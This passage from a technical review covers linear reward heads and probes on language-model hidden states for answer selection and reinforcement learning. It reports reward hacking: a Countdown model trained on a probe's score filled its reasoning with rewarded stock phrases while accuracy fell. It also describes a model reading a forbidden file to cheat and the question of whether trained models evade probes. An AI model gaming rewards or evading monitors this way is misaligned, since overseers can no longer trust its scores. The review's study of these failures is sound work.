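To correct this, Yu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward model's hidden states on typical answers. Its prediction error is large for unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of that error from the score. Accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 rose to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, selecting by the combined score gave only 11.0% accuracy, while ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1%, so using the reward model made selection worse on those tasks at large N. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found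 clear differences between the hidden states of normal answers and those of answers that exploit a reward, which fits the idea that high-scoring answers fall outside the region where the head is reliable.

### Q-Probe: choosing among samples with a linear head

An early test of selection with a linear probe came from Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Probe*. They drew k answers from a frozen model, scored each with a linear head on a hidden state, and picked answer i with probability

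exp(sᵢ/β) / Σ exp(sⱼ/β), summed over the k answers.

The constant β controls how strongly the method favors higher-scoring answers. If two answers score 1 and 0, the method picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time when β = 1 and almost always when β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the method approaches best-of-N.

Li and colleagues prove that as k grows, the distribution of chosen answers approaches

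π(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(s(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where p₀ is the original model's distribution and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This π maximises the expected score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p₀, a measure of how far π has moved from the original model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually pursues the same objective by changing the model's weights, so selection and training differ less in their aim than in how far they get.

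If the hidden states for a prompt are normally distributed with covariance matrix Σ, the limit for a linear head is the same distribution with its mean shifted by Σw/β, because the density is multiplied by exp(w·h/β). Every feature that correlates with the score therefore shifts too, even if it has nothing to do with quality. If the score has a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.1, the average score rises by 10 standard deviations. The original model almost never writes such answers, so its data can't show whether they are good. Choosing the highest-scoring of 48 samples raises the score by only about 2.2 standard deviations on average.

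For the main coding experiment, Li and colleagues trained probes on hidden states from layer 26 of Code-LLaMA-7B, using 464 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with unit tests. They compared three losses. Squared error and the logistic loss fit each program's result separately. The third loss is computed over a group of programs for the same problem and falls as the probe gives more selection probability to those that pass. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, including on HumanEval, which tests the probes on problems from another source.

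| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 29 | 24 |
| Most probable token at each step | 38 | 30 |
| Model fine-tuned on its own correct programs | 42 | 32 |
| Fine-tuned reward model, best of 48 | 34 | 26 |
| Linear probe, squared error, 48 samples | 38 | 29 |
| Linear probe, logistic loss, 48 samples | 40 | 32 |
| Linear probe, selection loss, 48 samples | 46 | 34 |
| The same with five solved examples in the prompt | 52 | 39 |
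| Perfect choice among 48 | 76 | 77 |

As the number of samples, k, rose, results kept improving with the selection loss but got slightly worse with the other two losses. Li and colleagues attribute this to the probes trained on individual programs, whose scores partly reflected how hard each problem was. Training on groups of answers to the same problem reduces this weakness, which pooled AUROC hides.

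Neither comparison with fine-tuning is quite fair. The fine-tuned model wrote one program per problem, while the probe chose from 48. The fine-tuned reward model also chose from 48, but 464 problems is a small training set for its adapters.

For human preference, they fitted a probe with the Bradley-Terry loss to about 40,000 pairs, a fifth of the data that the fine-tuning methods used. GPT-4 then compared each method's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. All the methods started from a LLaMA-7B model that had been through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and this model alone won 37.9% of the comparisons. Using the probe to choose the best of 48 sampled answers raised this to 50.1%, compared with 45.0% for Direct Preference Optimization and 51.5% for KTO, another preference fine-tuning method. Applying a probe to the KTO model gave 55.0%, so combining the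 two worked better than either alone. Most of the probe's gain came from the first five samples. Probes with one or two hidden layers overfitted and did worse than the linear one.

These models are old, but SWIFT's later best-of-N results also favour small heads on frozen backbones. Whether a head's benchmark accuracy predicts how well it selects answers will remain a question as models change.

### When the benchmark and the selection disagree

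*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026) examines that question most closely. It studies models that process both images and text, and its linear head uses the hidden state averaged over the answer's tokens. Its figures therefore don't transfer directly to text rewards read from the last token, though its mathematics does.

The researchers trained heads on frozen Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters; the smallest model's head has 2,048 weights. Training required no human preference labels, because the researchers used web captions as the preferred answers and edited them to make the rejected ones. Many edits changed a single fact, such as the colour of a fence. Others reordered sentences, attached the ending of another caption, or substituted the caption of a different image.

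In the 4-billion-parameter model, attaching the head six layers below the top instead of at the top layer raised accuracy by 5.8 points, from 57.5% to 63.3%, on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench. The researchers had chosen the layer on that benchmark, which probably inflates the gain. On VL-RewardBench, which they didn't use to choose the layer, the gain was 2.1 points overall and 7.4 points on questions about hallucination (descriptions of things that aren't in the image). With the 32-billion-parameter model, the head reached 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

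How much a frozen head could learn depended heavily on the pairs. The researchers compared 15,000 edited captions with 15,000 curated pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset with AI-generated preference labels, using the 2-billion-parameter model:

| Training pairs | Backbone | Multimodal RewardBench, all | Five categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited captions, all kinds of edit | Frozen | 68.2 | 58.4 |
| Curated pairs | Frozen | 57.7 | 54.4 |
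| Curated pairs | Trained | 68.6 | 61.3 |

Training the backbone on the curated pairs recovered 11 points overall and 7 on the five categories. With the backbone frozen, the head ordered only 55% of held-out curated pairs correctly, so the differences between those answers were hard to read linearly from the hidden states. The edited captions, by contrast, differed in ways the backbone already represented. They were also 2.4 times as long, which gave the head more text to learn from.

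Length biased the scores even though most edits preserved it. The five-category figure excludes a safety category where the result depended largely on whether the head preferred short or long answers. On that category, the 2-billion-parameter model's head was right 99.8% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model's head 18.7%. In a separate set of trained heads, the score correlated with length at −0.57 for the smaller model and +0.44 for the larger one. Training on pairs of equal length does little to determine how a head weights length, so the same training recipe can produce opposite biases.

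Two heads can also score about the same on a benchmark and still be different rewards. The researchers used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to compare each caption with its edited version. They trained one head on 15,000 pairs where the edit lowered the score most and another on 15,000 where the score hardly changed. On the five categories, the two heads were nearly tied at 59.7% and 60.3%. The first head scored lower than the second on VL-RewardBench's hallucination questions (72.0% compared with 78.4%) but higher on reasoning (63.4% compared with 56.8%).

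The 6.4-point gap on the 749 hallucination questions is unlikely to be chance, but the gap on the 317 reasoning questions could be. The reason for the split is less clear. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens, and in 43% of the pairs the edit came later than that, so the two heads may differ because of where in the caption the edits occurred. Either way, the result follows from the formula for w, since different difference vectors give different weights, and a benchmark tests only some of the directions in which two heads can differ.

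Benchmark accuracy was a poor guide to selection too. The researchers sampled 16 captions per image and counted how many of the chosen captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. Averaged over four combinations of prompts and models, 37% of captions written with greedy decoding had this error. A head trained on edited captions, with 68.2% accuracy on VL-RewardBench, chose captions with the error 40% of the time. Always choosing the best of the 16 would have lowered the rate to 8%.

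The heads did better on hard questions about images. When the 8-billion-parameter model answered, the smallest head chose correctly 77.6% of the time, compared with 66.8% for majority voting. But choosing the answer that a 2-billion-parameter model gave the highest probability was right 76.0% of the time and required no training. The head's lead over that method was within the noise. On two standard sets of questions, majority voting beat the head.

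A head trained on edited captions learns to detect edits, but selection requires detecting the model's own errors. The researchers therefore changed only the training pairs. They sampled answers from the model, labelled them with automatic checks, and paired correct with incorrect answers to the same prompt. Selecting captions with a head trained on 3,462 such pairs reduced the share that mentioned objects absent from the image to 32%, 5.1 points below the model's default captions. The improvement was 4.1 points on captioning prompts held out of training, but accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. For generated images, selecting with a head trained on the same kind of pairs raised the pass rate by 5.4 points over random choice.

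For captions, the same automatic check produced the labels and measured the final results, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error. A caption that names fewer objects also has fewer chances to name a wrong one. The loss on the benchmark may be avoidable. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the researchers continued training the earlier head on the model's own errors instead of training a new head from scratch, and its benchmark accuracy stayed about the same. They don't report how well that head selects.

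Poorly chosen preference pairs can teach the head the wrong distinction. In a control experiment, the preferred captions came from people and the rejected ones from the model, and the head learned to tell human from machine writing. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, and the captions it chose had more hallucinations than randomly chosen ones.

The evidence that the head can supply useful training data for the captioning model is weaker. The researchers fine-tuned the model on pairs of its own answers to prefer the one the head scored highest over the one it scored lowest. The share of captions that mentioned objects missing from the image fell from 44.6% to 39.0%. Training on randomly ordered pairs also reduced it, to 41.2%, so little of the improvement clearly came from the head.

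### Reinforcement learning on a probe's score

The largest positive result for training is in *Features as Rewards* by Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), who used probes on a frozen copy of Gemma-3-12B to train the same model to make fewer false claims. Their reward probes are attention probes with 8 to 32 heads that learn how to weight the tokens, so the result doesn't show that a linear head on the last token would suffice.

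The system works in four steps:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each is false.
2. For each claim with a probability of at least 0.7, the system asks the model to keep, retract or correct it.
3. A third probe scores corrections and a fourth scores retractions. Gemma also judges whether the response is readable and specific, and the system multiplies these judgments by the probe's score to get the reward.
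4. Reinforcement learning updates the model that writes the responses, while the copy that the probes read stays fixed.

The complete system reduced false claims by 58% when the probes also chose the best of 32 responses. Of this, 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, 13 from responses that resolved false claims, and 35 from inserting the responses into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the text more accurate. With the corrections left out of the text, the reduction was 31%, about what the untrained model achieved with monitoring and inserted corrections. Much of the benefit therefore depends on running the monitoring system alongside the model.

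The probes also worked better than the model's own ratings for choosing among responses. When the untrained Gemma wrote 256 responses to each false claim, responses chosen with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those chosen by Gemma's ratings from 1 to 10.

The main attraction of the probes is their low cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini 2.5 Pro check every response with web search for the first 300 training steps would have cost $344,064. Computing the probes' rewards cost about $3,818, roughly one-ninetieth as much. That figure excludes the cost of having Gemini grade about 628,000 responses to train the two reward probes, so developers save the most when they reuse the probes over many runs.

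The model made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so it didn't improve simply by saying less. Most standard benchmark scores barely changed. But the first two probes caught only 56% of the false claims, and the trained model handled 42% of those badly. The final evaluation used nearly the same Gemini set-up as the labelling, so it may share some of the labels' errors, though the researchers also checked examples by hand.

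Models trained against a probe can learn to score well on it without showing the behaviour it was meant to measure. This happened in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project that tried one linear correctness probe in several roles. The task was Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target and answers can be checked exactly. The probe read layer 16 of Qwen2.5-0.5B at the end of the model's reasoning and had an AUROC of 0.98. This partly reflected which problems were easy, since the probe's average score on a problem had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of correct solutions. Choosing the solution with the highest probe score out of 16 still raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

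When the probe's score was the only reward, 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.99, while the share of correct solutions fell from 57% to 32%. A second run, from an earlier version of the model, had the same outcome, and the trained model filled its reasoning with stock phrases about working step by step. Before reinforcement learning, these phrases had been more common in correct solutions, so the probe had learned to reward them. Afterwards, they appeared in every solution and were almost unrelated to correctness.

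Training didn't collapse when the probe was used in two more limited ways. In one, the reward was the probe's score multiplied by the result of the exact check. That result is at most 0.1 for wrong solutions, so a high probe score couldn't make up for a wrong answer. In the other, the probe chose four of every eight solutions for training, but the exact check supplied the reward. Neither improved accuracy by more than chance could explain. The study covers one task, and its experiments with the probe in training used a model with only half a billion parameters.

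### Why separate frozen weights help

If the head reads the hidden states of the model being trained, the score can rise because the model writes different text or because its weights change so that the same text produces a different hidden state. Some training methods pass gradients through the hidden state and push it directly along the head's weight vector w. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't, but each update still changes the hidden states, so they gradually become unlike those the head was fitted to.

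If the probe reads a separate frozen copy of the model, the same text always gets the same score, so the model in training can raise its score only by writing different text. Prasad and colleagues used a frozen copy throughout training and found no sign that their model had learned to evade the probes, though they accept that longer training might change this. Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded the scoring model from the latest checkpoint every round, so it changed along with the model in training. That may have contributed to the collapse, but the stock phrases suggest that a frozen copy wouldn't have prevented it entirely, because a model can exploit a head that rewards the wrong feature just by changing its text.

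When a probe loses accuracy during training, the hidden state may still contain the information it was fitted to detect. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a penalty based on a linear probe discouraged a model from reading a forbidden file to cheat at number puzzles. The original probe became less reliable for some of the trained models, but newly fitted linear probes scored 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint. Developers can therefore refit a probe on fresh labels during training and use it as a check, provided they keep it out of the reward. For qualities that no program can verify, people or a stronger judge have to provide those labels by rating a sample of new answers at intervals. If the reward keeps rising while their ratings stall or fall, developers should stop training or refit the reward head on the new answers.
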